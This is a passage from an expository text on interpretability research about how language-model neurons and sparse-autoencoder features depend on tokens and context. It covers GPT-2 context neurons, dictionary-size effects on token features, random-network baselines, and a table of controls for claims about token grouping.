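Here p_i depends only on the position, c(x_i) depends on the token x_i at that position, and the sum covers all positions up to the current one. The denominator is the only part that depends on the whole text. Six of the layer's heads attend over a long stretch of text, and their attention depends only weakly on which tokens are there. In these heads, the denominator is an average over many tokens, so it changes little between texts.

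Gibson measured the denominators on a single calibration text and treated them as constants. Each surrounding token x_i then adds a fixed score s(x_i), weighted by its position, to the neuron's input:

contribution of the six heads ≈ Σ p_i s(x_i)

One can calculate s for every token in the vocabulary without running the model on any more text. Suppose the positional weight is 0.05 at every position, and a neuron's scores are 6 for "colour", 8 for "London", −7 for "color", −5 for "Texas" and 0 for everything else. A passage with "colour" and "London" adds 0.05 × (6 + 8) = 0.7 to the neuron's input, while a passage with "color" and "Texas" subtracts 0.6, so the neuron can respond differently to the same "the" in the two passages.

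In GPT-2 small, "favour", "centre" and "BBC" raise the input of neuron 704, and "favor", "center" and "baseball" lower it. The neuron wasn't active on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons for kinds of text that the calibration text doesn't include. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion, elections or computer code.

To test the approximation, Gibson put "the" at the current position in 1,000 web texts and measured what the six heads contributed. For the typical context-sensitive neuron, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the measured contributions and left 14% of their variance unexplained. The estimates were less accurate for texts with an unusual number of very common words, such as the Bible, where they were consistently too low.

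Gibson reports hundreds of context-sensitive neurons, but the number depends on a cutoff chosen to select at least 100. A neuron passed if at least 20 tokens in the vocabulary had scores above 5 or below -5. Most of the selected neurons had a recognisable topic, though some responded to fragments and rare strings. The published list is cleaner than the full selection because the language model that labelled the neurons was also told to leave out incoherent and offensive ones.

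These results are consistent with the studies that found single-word neurons in the first layers. Gibson kept the input token fixed at "the", so the study measures only the variation that the token can't explain, like the difference between the two occurrences of "dog", and doesn't compare it with the differences between tokens. A neuron could react to British spelling and still have a high token share if its activation varied much more between words than with the spelling.

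The surrounding words also affect these neurons in a simple way. Each word contributes separately, and word order matters only through the positional weights. A description in terms of tokens can therefore still work, as long as it includes nearby tokens as well as the current one.

The method depends on GPT-2 adding a vector for each position to the embedding. Pythia instead rotates the vectors that its heads compare, so a head's preference for one token over another can change with position. Gibson considers such models much harder to analyse, so it is unclear how common these neurons are in the smallest Pythia models.

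### Features for a token in a context

Sparse autoencoders also find features that depend on both the token and its context. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on the 512 feed-forward neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. One dictionary contained over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text.

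These features also differ in what they predict. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing promotes general words such as "denominator" and "remainder". A larger dictionary has one feature for "the" in machine learning texts, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra texts, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

Small dictionaries also contained features that fired on every occurrence of one token, such as "P" at the start of a word. This puzzled the researchers, because a model doesn't need its feed-forward block to predict what usually follows a token. A larger dictionary instead contained many features for "P", each active in a different context and with its own effect on the prediction. The researchers concluded that the model had learned these narrower features and that the small dictionaries had merged them.

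The size of the dictionary can thus determine how much the token seems to explain. Suppose "the" makes up 7% of a text, and a feature has an activation of 1 on every "the" and 0 elsewhere. The token explains 100% of its variance. Now suppose a larger dictionary divides this feature into 100, each active on a different hundredth of the occurrences:

| | One feature for "the" | Each of 100 features for "the" |
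|---|---|---|
| Average activation on "the" | 1 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the token averages | 0.065 | 0.0000065 |
| Variance of the activation | 0.065 | 0.0007 |
| Share that the token explains | 100% | 0.9% |
| Token purity of the positions where it is active | 1 | 1 |

Token purity stays at 1 because each new feature is active only on "the". But the token now explains less than 1% of each feature's variance, because knowing that the token is "the" hardly helps us predict whether a particular feature is active. A claim that a feature or neuron is "for" a token should include both figures.

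### Token features in networks that have learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on a copy of their model with its weights in random order. This autoencoder still had many features for single tokens, including "span", "file" and "nature". Its other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as code. The researchers couldn't find good explanations for these features and concluded that training gives a model richer structure than the text alone would.

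Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended this control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Initial | As they were before training | As they were before training |
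| Randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones | Random, in the same way |
| Randomised except embeddings | Random, in the same way | Learned |
| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 random features. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to predict whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect explanation gives 1.

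In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model overlapped with those for the random versions, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The autoencoders also reproduced the activations of the trained and random models roughly equally well. The randomised versions, whose weights were on the same scale as the learned ones, resembled the trained model more than its initial version did.

The results for small models are less worrying. In Pythia-70M, explanations of features from random networks scored lower than those from the trained model, and the gap narrowed only in larger models. The scores also clearly separated the trained network from the random one in the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied. A good score is therefore more informative for a very small model, but it isn't enough to show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

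Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference in token entropy, which is low if a feature responds to only a few tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, so features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In the random networks, it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way. We should therefore expect single-token features from a network that has learned nothing. Signs of learning are more likely to appear in features that respond to more than a single token.

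#### Why this happens

A random network still gives every occurrence of a token the same embedding, and the residual stream carries that embedding forward. The noise control fails because it has no consistent vector for a token such as "nature", so an autoencoder can't learn a feature for it. The shared embedding doesn't explain why the features look so sparse and orderly. Heap and colleagues suggest two possible reasons.

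One possible explanation for why an autoencoder can find features in a random network is that the input is already in superposition and the network preserves it. Suppose an embedding x is approximately Dz, where z lists the strengths of many features, few of which are active, and each column of D is one feature's direction. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is approximately (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder can still find them.

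The other possibility is that random networks make their inputs look sparser. The researchers tested this by passing artificial data through a small random feed-forward network. Before the data passed through the network, autoencoders needed far fewer active features to describe data made from sparse features than to describe random noise. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller, so the network's output seems to be fairly sparse whatever the input. Word embeddings also became easier to describe with few features after passing through a random network.

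Both explanations could be true, and Heap and colleagues leave open which one matters more in real transformers. They also don't claim that autoencoders fail on trained models. A feature for "nature" in a random network correctly describes the network as passing on the token's identity, but it isn't evidence of a learned computation.

### Controls for a claim about tokens

Claims that parts of a model group by token can mean several different things, and each needs its own control:

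| Claim | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The token predicts the activation | Use token averages from one text to predict activations on another | The predictions are poor |
| The part responds to the token, not to its usual context | Put the token in unusual contexts, and other tokens in its usual one | The activation follows the context |
| The group is purer than chance | Shuffle the tokens among the groups | Purity hardly falls |
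| The grouping is at the right level of detail | Repeat the analysis with more features or clusters | The group splits by context |
| Training produced the grouping | Repeat the analysis on a random network | Similar groups appear |
| The model needs the part for this token in particular | Ablate random parts of the same size and location, and test other tokens too | Random parts do as much damage, or other predictions suffer equally |

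Few studies run more than two or three of these. For example, neither Shilov and colleagues nor Gordon and colleagues repeated their search on an untrained model.

The random network should come in two versions, one with all weights randomized and one that keeps the trained embeddings, because the embedding tables can produce token groups by themselves. "Dog" and "dog" have similar embeddings in a trained model, so random neurons would often respond to both. If a group appears with the trained embeddings but disappears when they are randomized too, it probably comes from the embedding tables rather than from a circuit in the layers between them.

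Groups that share a predicted token, such as most of Michaud and colleagues' gradient clusters, also need this control. A shared token can make gradients similar by itself, so such clusters could appear even before a model has learned any reason for its predictions.
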